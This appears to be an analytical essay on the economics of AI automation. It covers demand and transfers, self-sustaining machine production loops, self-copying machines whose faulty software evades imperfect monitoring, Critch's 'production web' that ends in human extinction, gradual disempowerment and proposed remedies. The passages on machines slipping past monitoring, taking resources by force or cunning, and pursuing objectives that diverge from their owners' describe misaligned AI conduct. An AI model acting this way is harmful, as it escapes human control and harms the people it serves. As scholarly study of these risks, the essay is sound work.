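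Imas doesn't expect output to shrink, because people want only so much of any one good but keep finding new goods to want. The price of artificial light has fallen by a factor of about 40,000 since 1800. Nobody bought 40,000 times as much light, but people did start buying air conditioning and foreign holidays. In Empiricrafting's interview *Alex Imas*, he adds that people will pay for things simply because others can't have them. Output would therefore shrink only if owners were satisfied with what they have, interest rates couldn't fall far enough, and governments did nothing, all at once.

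Owners who don't want to consume more can invest. If their savings pay for new machines, the money becomes income for the machines' makers and total spending doesn't fall. But firms won't build factories if they expect no customers. In Imas's example, keeping output at 100 would require investment to rise from 15% of output to over 50%, which he thinks is unrealistic without many more profitable projects. When the example includes investment and interest rates can't fall far enough, output drops to about 37. Whether firms could keep investing only to supply one another, without consumers, is a separate question.

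The demand argument depends on owners saving too much, but too little saving can also shrink an economy. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which low wages leave young people with little to save. The stock of machines and buildings then shrinks over time, and later generations are poorer even though technology keeps improving.

### Transfers

A government can also move the money back. In the first example, household spending returns to 77 if the government takes 20 of the owners' 60 and gives it to workers. The government would need less if it bought things itself. It could tax owners 18 and spend all of it, which would add 9 to total spending, because the owners would have spent half of the money anyway. Or it could borrow and spend 9 that owners were not going to spend or invest.

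Imas prefers a public investment fund, like the one that pays Alaska's residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. A fund that owned a third of the capital could give people 20 a year without a new tax on AI companies. But it would first have to acquire the capital, which gets harder as owners become richer and more influential. In Chen's simulations, large transfers keep the labour share above 40% if they begin within six months, but transfers that start late have to be much larger to do the same.

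### Who buys American output now

Households still buy most of what the United States produces, spending $22.3 trillion a year. If that spending is still about 68% of GDP, as it was in early 2024, GDP is roughly $33 trillion, and a shift of one percentage point of GDP from consumption to investment would be about $330 billion a year.

The past fifty years count against the argument that demand will collapse as pay's share of domestic income falls. That share has fallen since its peak in 1970, yet consumer spending has risen from about 60% of GDP because other income and borrowing made up for the lost pay. They may not do so again if pay's share falls as far in ten years as it did in the past fifty.

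Spending is also concentrated among people with high incomes. Chen cites estimates that the top fifth of earners account for between 47% and 65% of American consumer spending, depending on the method, and uses 59%. That 59% seems high, because survey data show the top fifth of households spending about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth. At that ratio, their share could be at most 52%, even if all other households spent as little as the bottom fifth. Surveys may miss some of what the rich spend, so the true share is uncertain.

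Many people in the top fifth do office work that AI might take over. Because spending is so concentrated among them, layoffs in this group would cost shops more than the same number of layoffs among cleaners. But well-paid workers also save more than cleaners do, so when a lawyer's salary becomes a shareholder's profit, spending falls by less than in the example with 95% and 50%.

Many of the same households own shares, whose value affects how much they spend. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, rejected the claim that only AI investment had kept the United States out of recession in 2025. He judged that high share prices had so far supported spending more than AI-related construction and equipment had. But he found that AI investment was strong while other parts of GDP were weak, and warned that this investment could fall sharply.

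Estimates of AI's contribution to growth depend heavily on how analysts treat imports. The national accounts have no category for AI, so analysts add up spending on computers, software and data-centre buildings, some of which is unrelated to AI. Many of the chips are imported. Suppose GDP grows by $200 billion in a year when AI investment grows by $150 billion, of which $90 billion pays for extra imported equipment. GDP measures only domestic production, so AI investment contributes $60 billion, or 30% of the growth. The other $90 billion is demand for goods made in other countries. If analysts don't subtract it, AI investment appears to account for 75% of the growth.

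### What a rising investment share would mean

If investment took up more of GDP and consumption less, firms would be using more of the economy's labour, energy and materials to build equipment. This might mean that the economy was serving households less, and that the people who decide what to build were thinking less about what households want. But it might also mean that households were consuming less now so that they could consume more later, as a family that spends a year building a greenhouse eats fewer vegetables that year and more afterwards.

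Suppose an economy produces 100, and consumption falls from 70 to 60 while investment rises by 10. If the new equipment later raises output to 130 and consumption returns to 70% of output, households consume 91. If each new factory only supplies other factories, household consumption may stay at 60. The statistics for the first few years would look the same in both cases.

Consumption also falls at first in Fornaro and Wolf's favourable scenario, in which the central bank keeps everyone in work. The boom begins with investment, and workers' consumption falls most. Workers consume more than they did at the start only after firms have built up enough capital. An early fall in the consumption share therefore does not rule out a good outcome for households.

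The two cases should become easier to tell apart over time, particularly for equipment that doesn't last. A railway can still be usable if its passengers arrive decades after it is built, but other equipment wears out much sooner. Fornaro and Wolf assume that 15% of capital wears out each year, at which rate half is gone in a little over four years. If data centres full of chips wear out that quickly and household consumption has still not risen after several years, their owners must already be replacing equipment that has never served a household.

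## Whether production could sustain itself without people

A closed production loop is a set of firms that supply all of one another's inputs and need no human workers or customers. For example, a data centre could sell only to other firms, which in turn supply its chips, its power and everything else it uses up. Its owner could then keep replacing equipment without ever serving a household. Such a loop can last only if it produces at least as much as it uses up and can pay for its own upkeep. Even then, somebody has to start it, and it isn't obvious why anyone would.

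### Steel and mining robots

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander described a loop of just two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to get steel. Each sells its product either for money or for the other's product, if that is cheap enough. If they traded only with each other, they could fill the universe with steel and robots, whether or not anybody else wanted either.

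Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 12 tonnes in the year it lasts. A hundred robots then produce 1,200 tonnes, enough to build 120 robots for the next year. If a robot sells for 11 tonnes, its maker and the mining company that buys it each gain a tonne, so neither needs money from outside. The table shows what happens to the first hundred robots if people take some of the steel, or if the robots produce less.

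| Yield per robot | Steel people take each year | Robots after 1 year | Robots after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tonnes | 0 | 120 | 249 |
| 12 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 110 | 174 |
| 12 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 100 | 100 |
| 12 tonnes | 300 tonnes | 90 | 26 |
| 9 tonnes | 0 | 90 | 59 |

People can take 200 tonnes a year forever, but if they take 300, hardly any robots remain after six years. At a yield of 9 tonnes, the loop shrinks even if people take nothing, and survives only if someone keeps adding steel. The technology is the same whether people take 200 tonnes or none, so an inspector who looked only at the robots and mines could not tell whether the economy supported people or ran pointlessly.

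Alexander said he knew too little to judge whether a whole economy could form such a loop. A robot contains motors, batteries, sensors and chips, and a closed loop would have to make all of them, along with the machines that make them. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that robots will be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. But the saving shrinks as robots push down wages. If the worker cost $3 an hour, the robot would take more than a year to pay for itself, not counting electricity and repairs. The estimate is a good reason to expect firms to buy the first robots, but it doesn't show that robots could make all the parts for more robots.

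### Von Neumann's growth model

John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, worked out how fast a loop with any number of goods can grow. His economy consists of processes that each turn some goods into others over a fixed period. Goods are made mainly from other goods, and the model explicitly allows two goods to help make each other. Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers. A worker's food is an input to production, just like a machine's fuel.

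Suppose process i uses a_ij units of good j and produces b_ij units of it, and the economy runs the process at intensity x_i. The economy can grow by a factor α each period if, for every good j,

Σ x_i b_ij ≥ α Σ x_i a_ij.

The economy has to make at least α times as much of each good as it uses up. Von Neumann looked for the intensities that allow the largest α. For Alexander's two companies, α is 1.2 if both steps fit into one year.

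There may be more known processes than goods, so part of the problem is finding which processes such an economy would use. A larger robot that yields 17 tonnes of steel but takes 15 to build would grow the loop by only 13% a year. An economy growing as fast as it could would not use this robot, even though it yields more steel than the smaller one.

Adding a good usually slows the loop's growth. Suppose each robot also needs a chip, and a robot working in the chip factory makes 30 chips a year. Four of the hundred robots then have to move there from the mine. The other 96 produce 1,152 tonnes, enough for 115 robots, so growth falls from 20% to 15%. A single part that only people can make is enough to keep the loop dependent on them. If only people could make the chips and they made 110 a year, there could never be more than 110 robots, however much steel there was.

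Von Neumann also found prices and an interest rate for his economy. Every process in use earns exactly the interest rate, no other process would earn more, and the interest rate equals the growth rate. According to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, in a version with consumption the two rates are equal only if owners consume none of their profits. If they consume a fraction c, growth falls to g = r(1 − c), where r is the rate of profit. In the steel loop r is 20%, so if the owners take half of the 200 spare tonnes, the stock of robots grows by 10%, as in the table. The economy therefore grows fastest when nobody consumes anything beyond what production requires. Von Neumann assumed there was no such extra consumption to keep the mathematics manageable, not to recommend it.

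He also assumed that natural resources would never run short. Growing at 20% a year, the steel loop would be a thousand times its original size after 38 years, so any real supply of ore or energy would soon limit it.

### Korinek's model of humans and machines

Economists usually treat people as agents who consume goods and supply labour, and machines as objects that absorb investment and supply capital services. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes both in the same terms. Each absorbs part of what the economy produces to maintain itself, improve or multiply, and supplies something that production needs. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same."

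In the simplest version of the model, output is Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T), where L_h and L_m are the work of humans and machines, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and T is a fixed resource, such as land or energy. Humans absorb X_h of the output and machines absorb X_m, so X_h + X_m = Y. Korinek's "absorption frontier" shows every combination of human and machine numbers that the economy can sustain.

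Suppose an island's orchards yield 100 rations of fruit a day without any work. Each person eats one ration a day, and each machine burns one as fuel. Machines can raise the harvest, but because the amount of land is fixed, each extra machine adds less than the one before. Let the daily harvest be 100 + 20√M rations, where M is the number of machines.

| Machines | Harvest | Rations machines burn | People the island can feed |
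|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25 | 200 | 25 | 175 |
| 100 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 400 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 583 | 583 | 583 | 0 |

Each of the first 100 machines adds more food than it burns, so the island can feed more people. Korinek calls such machines symbiotic for humans. Machines beyond the first 100 compete with people for the harvest. The harvest is largest in the last row of the table, where no food is left for people. If even the first machine had added less food than it burned, machines would have competed with people from the start, which is Korinek's case of low machine productivity.

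The last row describes a machine-only economy. Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". Here "possible" means only that the equations have a solution without people, and "for the machines" means only that machines absorb all the output. Korinek notes that they could do so without being conscious, so he doesn't claim that anybody would benefit.

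The frontier also doesn't determine where the economy ends up. If the islanders owned the machines and wanted fruit, they would stop at 100 machines. The number would rise further only if someone else controlled the harvest and preferred more machines. Korinek thinks that could happen legally if machines started with some property or accumulated it by being more productive or patient, as an ownerless fund might. It could also happen through force or superior cunning, much as computer viruses already take resources without permission.

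A self-sustaining machine economy is dangerous for people because land and energy are scarce. If they were unlimited, machines could not outbid people for them, and a machine economy could grow to any size alongside a human one. In a later talk, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) compares people with horses, which lived in symbiosis with humans for centuries until tractors made them useless on farms. But unlike horses, people own nearly everything that machines would have to buy, so the comparison fits people without property much better than it fits property owners.

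In the same talk, Korinek divides up the US economy of mid-2018. He counts household consumption, 68% of GDP, as absorption by humans and investment, 18%, as absorption by machines. He treats the government's 17% as shared. (The total exceeds 100% because the country imported more than it exported.) He considers the machines' figure far too low, since most of what AI systems absorb counts as intermediate spending by firms. But investment also includes new houses, which people live in, so in that respect the figure is too high. Most of the equipment that firms buy also still helps to make something for households, so it is hard to describe it as absorbed by machines for their own sake.

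### Breakaway

Robots that can build robots still have to be paid for. Part of the money for investment comes from workers' savings, such as pension contributions, and automation may reduce the wages that people save from. Edhan and Hellman ask under what condition automation could continue without those savings. They define a surplus, B, as saving from the income of capital and artificial labour, minus the investment needed to maintain the machines and keep automating. They call the condition B ≥ 0 "breakaway", meaning that this saving is enough to cover the investment.

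Suppose output is 100 and physical capital earns 35 of it. The other 65 is labour-type income, which people and artificial labour divide between them. Whoever receives the income of capital or artificial labour saves 30% of it, and continued automation requires an investment of 20. If artificial labour earns a share q of the labour-type income, then

B = 0.3 × (35 + 65q) − 20.

| Artificial labour's share of labour-type income | People's pay | Saving without workers | Surplus B |
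|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65 | 10.5 | −9.5 |
| 25% | 48.8 | 15.4 | −4.6 |
| 49% | 33.2 | 20.1 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 16.3 | 25.1 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 10 |

Breakaway comes when artificial labour earns about 49% of labour-type income. People still earn a third of all income then, and many jobs that bundle several tasks may still need a person. The threshold rises to 69% if owners save 25% instead of 30%, and breakaway never comes if they save less than 20%. The numbers here are invented, and Edhan and Hellman don't estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway.

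Before breakaway, automation can undermine its own funding. When artificial labour earns 25% of labour-type income, workers have to provide the missing 4.6 of funding, which is about 9% of their pay. If firms tried to automate faster and needed 24 of funding instead of 20, workers would have to provide 8.6, or 18% of their pay. They might not save that much, particularly if they were worried about their jobs.

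Breakaway may not last either. In Edhan and Hellman's simplest version, the cost of automating at a given pace is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do. Suppose that when machines do 90% of tasks, the 20 consists of 18 for maintenance and 2 for further automation. At 99%, automating at the same pace costs 20 and the total rises to 38, which is more than capital and artificial labour could save even if they earned everything. The economy would fall back below breakaway unless output grew or the required pace slowed. Edhan and Hellman allow for a slower pace, since there may be fewer attractive investments outside automation by then.

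They also find that automation can move an economy toward breakaway while making it poorer. Suppose firms give machines tasks that people do slightly better, so that output falls from 100 to 98 while artificial labour's share rises from 49% to 55%. Saving without workers still rises, from 20.1 to 20.8, because income has moved from workers to the machines' owners. The surplus improves as long as the required investment rises by less than 0.7.

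Edhan and Hellman's concept of breakaway concerns finance, specifically which kind of income the savings come from. It leaves open who owns the capital and the artificial labour. In the example, a thousand families could own everything, or every citizen could own an equal part. When the economy reaches breakaway, investment takes 20 of the 100, and people can consume the other 80. Even well past breakaway, an economy could still spend most of its effort producing what people consume.

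The steel loop has a different property, the ability to physically reproduce itself. An economy could have either property without the other. Investors could pay for more automation without workers' savings but still depend on people to make one essential part. Or robots could be able to build everything, while their owners spent so much that they still needed workers' savings to build more robots.

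### Alexander's argument from human demand

Alexander doubted that a pointless economy would arise, mainly for a historical reason. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other companies. Later companies could sell to earlier ones, but each chain of customers still ended in a person. A very rich person could pay for a closed loop of companies that sold only to one another, but Alexander could not see why anyone would want one. Without that demand, companies would create closed loops only by accident.

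This explains why companies start, but they may continue for other reasons. The battery company began by selling to makers of family cars and could switch to trucks without anyone founding a new firm. If it earned enough from trucks, it would survive after families stopped buying cars. Still, given Alexander's history, anyone who predicts a closed loop has to explain how a set of firms came to include every supplier it needs, when all of them started by selling to customers outside it.

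As an example of an accident, Alexander pointed to two pricing programs that raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. One program might always charge 0.2% less than its rival, while the other always charges 27% more. Each rule could seem sensible to the seller who chose it, but together they raise the price by about 27% each time both programs update, so a $100 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds.

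But this loop involved only prices, not production. Nobody had to print a book, find a buyer or pay a supplier, so the programs could continue until a person noticed. Two firms that traded real steel and robots would use up ore and energy every day. If the robots yielded 9 tonnes instead of 12, or the mine needed a part from outside, the firms would run out of something. An accidental loop in production is therefore much harder to sustain than one in pricing. Investors would usually notice too, because they expect to spend their profits eventually. They tend to sell when an industry grows for years without any final customer, and people later describe that growth as a bubble.

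Alexander also describes a kind of accident that can happen without a loop. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people at the end of the chain, and each layer serves its customer slightly wrongly, the mine could end up serving hardly anyone. Suppose 99% of what each layer does is useful to the next. After ten layers, 90% of the work still serves people, but after a hundred, only 37% does. If each layer is only 95% useful to the next, less than 1% of the work serves people after a hundred layers. Alexander's example was a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the ocean. He wasn't sure whose needs that would serve. Andrew Critch's story of a "production web" of automated companies describes a similar drift away from serving people.

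The multiplication exaggerates the problem if customers can change suppliers. A steelworks that receives the wrong ore complains or buys elsewhere, however many layers separate it from households. Errors accumulate only where the customer can't see them or doesn't mind them. Traders wouldn't mind the platforms' waste, because they would get exactly what they paid for. The waste would come from a contest in which one trader's gain is largely another's loss, so switching suppliers wouldn't reduce it.

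### Prices in a fully automated economy

An automated economy could also remain useful to people if the system that ran it aimed to produce what they buy. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) imagines an economy in which people take no part in production or management. Its goal is to maximise consumption, with each good weighted by the price people pay for it. He compares purchases to votes on what the economy should make.

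People never buy most of the goods that production requires, which makes it difficult to decide how many of them to make. A household buys a frying pan, for example, but not mining robots. McAllester gives such internal goods a price of zero, so making more of them has no value in itself. To decide how many robots to build, he uses a result by Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist who won a Nobel Prize in 1975. Kantorovich showed how to derive "shadow prices" for internal goods from the prices of the goods that people do buy.

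Suppose people pay $20 for a pan, and a tonne of steel makes 100 pans at no other cost. A tonne of steel is then worth $2,000. A robot takes 10 tonnes to build, so it costs $20,000, and it yields 12 tonnes, worth $24,000. If ore is limited, the remaining $4,000 is the value of the ore for those 12 tonnes, or about $333 per tonne of steel. At these prices the mine, the robot maker and the pan maker all break even. Kantorovich's theorem, as McAllester states it, is that no small change to a plan can improve it if and only if there are prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process makes a profit.

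A central planner could therefore hand each process to a separate agent and tell it to seek profit at the shadow prices. By the same theorem, if a company in a closed loop turned its spare steel into something nobody wanted, it would earn nothing from the product and couldn't pay $333 for its ore, so the pan maker's suppliers would outbid it. The price of the pan therefore limits what firms can profitably make, even if they never deal with a household.

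These conclusions depend on McAllester's choice of human purchases as the goal. Under Kantorovich's theorem, the shadow price of each input in the chain of production reflects its contribution to a given goal, but the theorem doesn't determine what that goal is. If the planner valued robots for their own sake, the same mathematics would produce shadow prices for an economy that makes robots.

McAllester also leaves open whether an automated system might find harmful ways to pursue the goal as the economy changes. For example, it could raise total spending by making fewer goods. If people would buy 100 pans at $20 or 80 pans at $30, cutting production from 100 to 80 raises spending from $2,000 to $2,400. A system that tried only to raise total spending would make this cut, but one that treated prices as fixed would not. McAllester sets aside the fact that rich people have more money to vote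 with than poor people, though he suggests that equal basic incomes would make prices a better guide to what people value.

The prices also have to come from real human choices. If most buying agents chose Ben's soup out of a shared habit, or because a third party had manipulated them, which Hadfield and Koh consider possible, the planner would mistake their choice for a human preference. The error would then spread through the shadow prices to the tin maker, the steelworks and the mine.

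### Machines that copy themselves

Alexander expected closed loops to arise only by accident, and therefore thought them unlikely. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) examine an economy in which a small accident can be enough to create one, because the machines copy their own mistakes.

In the model, each firm owns one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software divides its output between new machines and goods for people, and is copied onto each new machine. Suppose a machine produces 1.5 units. Good software uses one unit to replace the machine and makes 0.5 units of consumer goods, which just pays for the electricity. A copying error then creates software that makes 1.2 machines and only 0.3 units of goods. If both kinds get the same amount of electricity, faulty machines that start as one in a thousand could become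 the majority after 38 generations.

Whether faulty machines spread depends on what buyers can see. If buyers can read the software perfectly, the faulty machines can sell for nothing. A firm that owns one then earns 0.3 from goods and pays 0.5 for electricity, so it does better to leave the machine unplugged. Ely and Szentes show that an efficient economy can keep faulty machines from spreading in this way, but only at some prices. If all machines sell for the same price, the faulty ones spread even when buyers can tell them apart.

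If buyers can't tell the machines apart, all machines must sell for the same price, say one unit of goods. The owner of a faulty machine loses 0.2 units of goods but gains 0.2 machines, which she can sell for the same amount, so she has no reason to stop it. Since electricity is limited, each machine gets less as their number grows. Eventually each machine makes exactly one copy of itself and nothing else, and human consumption falls to zero. Machines and electricity then have a price of zero because they are no use to anyone.

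Most real cases lie in between, so Ely and Szentes also let buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies each machine made. They conclude that any imperfection in the signal, however small, makes the economy without consumption the only stable one. Suppose a good machine's signal can fall anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and the errors follow a triangular distribution, so large errors are rarer than small ones. Then 12.5% of the time, a machine that makes 1.05 copies has a signal above 1.1, which shows that it isn't a good machine. If buyers destroy all its copies whenever that happens, its kind dies out, because 1.05 × 0.875 is less than 1. But a machine that makes 1.01 copies has a signal above 1.1 only 0.5% of the time. Since 1.01 × 0.995 is about 1.005, its kind grows by half a percent per generation.

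The faulty machines multiply slowly, reaching about 140 times their original number after 1,000 generations. That takes a thousand years for robots that last a year, but six weeks for software that copies itself every hour. If errors were a tenth as large, the same growth would take about 100,000 generations. The theorem concerns what is stable in the very long run, and better monitoring can greatly delay the growth of faulty machines.

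The result also depends on the shape of the errors. Ely and Szentes assume a continuous distribution in which very large errors are very rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely instead, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would be detected 5% of the time. The number of such machines would then fall by about 4% per generation, and an efficient economy could survive with imperfect signals. Their claim about "even the slightest departure from perfect transparency" is therefore too strong as a general claim about monitoring.

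People in the model are also unusually helpless. They can unplug a machine but can't correct its software, reinstall a clean copy or agree to shut down a whole generation, all of which software companies do routinely. Ely and Szentes let humans control the electricity because this seemed to favour humans, but it helps very little when each owner decides alone and can't tell which machine to unplug.

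Domestication is a more hopeful case of selection, because farmers breed animals for docility. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Simon Friederich and a co-author use it to answer Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that natural selection will favour selfish AI. They argue that people with foresight choose which systems to build and buy, and can select for obedience even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be a grave danger. The buyers in Ely and Szentes' model have a harder task than a farmer, who can easily see which dog bites. They are trying to spot a machine that makes one copy too many in a hundred.

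## What drives the process and what could halt it

According to Kulveit and colleagues, four pressures push firms to hand over work, and later authority, to machines: competition, the ease of copying AI, lighter regulation of machines than of workers, and falling investment in human skills. Alexander could not see why anyone would want a set of firms that sold only to one another, but in this account it could arise without anyone wanting it.

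### Four pressures on firms

Competition can lead companies to cut human supervision as well as human labour. Suppose an insurer uses software to settle claims and pays an employee $6 per claim to check the result. The check is worth paying for if it prevents errors that would cost the insurer $8. If better software reduces those errors to $4, a rival that drops the check saves $2 a claim and can lower its prices, and the other insurers have to follow. But this calculation leaves out losses that fall on customers. If the errors also cost customers $5 that they never recover, the check prevents $9 of harm for $6, and insurers still drop it. A law that made insurers liable for the $5 would give them a reason to bring the check back.

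Software that works for one firm can be copied for others. A hospital that wants ten more radiologists has to find ten people with years of training, whereas a program costs about as much to develop for one user as for thousands. If development costs $50 million, 50 firms would each have to pay $1 million to cover it, but 5,000 firms would each pay only $10,000. Early adopters can therefore make the program cheaper for everyone else. The cost of running a program doesn't fall in the same way, which is one reason Andon Labs' café loses money.

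Taxes and labour rules can make a firm choose a machine even when a person would do the work for less. Suppose a worker costs her employer $30 an hour, of which $10 goes to taxes and social contributions, and a machine costs $25. The employer saves $5 by replacing her, although she takes home only $20. The government loses the $10. If it makes up the loss by raising taxes on the remaining workers, machines become cheaper than people for more jobs.

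People may also stop learning skills before machines can replace them. Training that costs $100,000 and raises pay by $10,000 a year takes ten years to pay off. A student who expects machines to take over the job in eight years won't start, even if the machines turn out to need fifteen. Firms then struggle to find trained people, which gives them another reason to automate. But a shortage also raises pay. If training raised pay by $15,000 a year, it would pay off in under seven years, and some students would take the risk.

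### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes where such choices might lead. In his story, software companies sell an assistant that advises managers. Managers discover it can direct their staff for them, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they soon need no inputs from other companies, and most of them retire their human workers on generous terms.

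Critch calls this group of firms a production web. Unlike Alexander, he gives a reason why firms that began by selling to people might end up relying on one another. Suppose a builder has to negotiate ten contracts, one after another, and each takes 48 hours with a human-run supplier but one hour with an automated one. Replacing the first human-run supplier cuts the total from 480 hours to 433, making the negotiations 11% faster. Replacing the last cuts it from 57 hours to 10, making them nearly six times as fast. The pressure on human-run firms therefore grows as fewer of them remain.

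For a long time the web sells people excellent goods at very low prices. Regulators can't trace its payments, and courts that judge companies by their effect on consumers find nothing wrong. Even the directors can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people agree that the web threatens them, they depend on it too much to stop it. It gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

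In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, with the same outcome. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if different people lead or someone wanders off and soon rejoins. If competition drives the process, shutting down one company achieves little, because another takes its place. Critch would therefore try to reduce the competitive pressure and give AI systems strong preferences against marginalising people.

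Critch's story explains the growth of the web better than it explains the extinction. Owners who still controlled their companies could order them to leave the farmland alone. Critch answers this by supposing that the companies' real objectives come out of training, are hard to inspect, and only loosely match what anyone intended. Better methods for checking what an AI system pursues might therefore prevent the extinction he describes. They would do less to prevent the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which machine-run firms outbid people for land even though every system may be doing what its owner asks.

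### States that no longer need their citizens

Governments could in principle stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would keep wanting to. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025. In this account, governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. If taxes on AI profits paid for the state, and machines did the policing, a government would lose much less by ignoring the public.

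Losing economic power could cost people political power, and companies that grew rich from automation could lobby against limits on it. A basic income could replace lost wages and let households pay their bills, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed them economically.

Kulveit and colleagues' main precedent is the rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue. It needs little tax from its citizens, so they have less reason to take part in politics. It can also use this income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

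Oil states don't all support the argument, though. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries with many public jobs and subsidies. Their citizens have little say in government but mostly live well above subsistence, so they are closer to relative than absolute disempowerment. The paper also calls Norway a rentier state, but the country was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The institutions a country has before the money arrives may matter more than where the money comes from. Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory, since democracies spend heavily on people who no longer work or fight but still vote.

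An automated state could be worse than an oil state in one respect. Oil revenue can pay soldiers and police but can't replace them, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces. Those people can refuse orders, a risk that a government with automated forces would not face.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objected in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that such scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback. People lose income and influence, which makes it easier to take away more, and hardly anybody fights back. He finds this implausible. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. These revolts often had only short-lived effects, but he takes them as evidence that disruptive technology provokes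 organised opposition.

Jedlička also expects forecasts themselves to change behaviour. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A forecast of human obsolescence could instead prevent what it predicts, if enough people believe the forecast and act to stop it from coming true. A student who decides not to train as a radiologist because of such a forecast might also join a union or a political party. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which these reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development, which could come before very capable AI exists.

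Jedlička sees signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and union action in creative industries, such as the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. He acknowledges that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, but thinks they could grow because many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers. Lawmakers and businesses can also resist, as when American states ban AI personhood or airlines refuse bookings from AI agents.

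Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, so Jedlička overstates how much they leave out. They argue that these methods will lose their force, because employers can replace strikers with AI and governments can use surveillance to break up protests before they grow. Duvenaud gave a further reason in an interview a year before Jedlička's paper. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, he said, the state could not stay as tolerant of disruption as it is today and survive, so it would restrict civil liberties. Wiblin noticed a tension, since people would lose their political power because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud accepted that description. He also expects candidates to promise voters that humans will stay in charge, then find that competition leaves them no workable way to keep the promise.

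A strike can stop production only while some of the work still needs people. If machines do nine of a factory's ten steps, the people who do the tenth can still shut it down completely. But a small group is cheap to buy off. If ten workers can stop a plant that earns $100,000 a day, the company can offer each of them $1 million to retire, at a total cost of 100 days' earnings. The generous retirement packages in Critch's story could work this way, compensating the last workers but doing nothing for younger people who might have wanted those jobs.

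Resistance will probably also vary by country. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global and permanent, whereas Jedlička expects different regions to take different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. The EU and China both have binding rules on AI, so Kulveit and colleagues go too far in saying that AI systems operate in a "regulatory vacuum".

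Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He allows that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt. He admits that he has not worked out when each of his mechanisms would be decisive. His critique is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but little basis for predicting how the process would end. Some restraints don't require protest, such as weak consumer demand that makes new factories unprofitable.

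### What each remedy would protect

Alexander worried that automated firms would find loopholes in the rules meant to restrain them. The table lists one possible loophole for each main proposal.

| Remedy | Role it protects | Possible loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Shares for every citizen | Owning | Companies sell cheap new shares to their affiliates |
| Guaranteed income | Paying for consumption | The payment rises more slowly than rents |
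| Property reserved for humans | Owning | A person holds the title for a machine-run firm |
| Token tax | Paying, if citizens get the revenue | Companies run AI models on their own computers |
| Required human approval | Allocating capital | One person approves thousands of decisions |

Shares would give people without jobs a claim on profits, but the claim needs protection. Suppose citizens own all 100 shares of a company worth $1,000, so each share is worth $10. If the managers sell 100 new shares to an affiliate for $2 each, the company will be worth $1,200 and each share only $6. Courts can stop such deals if somebody notices and sues.

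Owners can also miss out on growth elsewhere. Duvenaud gave Wiblin the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly did not share in the new industrial wealth. A public fund that bought part of every new company would avoid this problem. Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70% to 80%, but he concedes that he has no conclusive argument that people couldn't collect a small share of the machines' output forever.

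A guaranteed income would keep people in the economy as customers even if they owned nothing. Duvenaud worries that if the total paid out is fixed, every group gains by arguing that others deserve less, though he accepts that people could also campaign together for a larger total. Anton Korinek has proposed both a guaranteed income and property reserved for humans. If land ownership were limited to people, machine-run firms could still rent land and drive up rents for everyone else. Reserving some land for homes and farms would protect tenants as well as owners.

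### Taxing tokens

Governments would need new revenue to pay for such transfers. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of GDP that taxes on labour can raise:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

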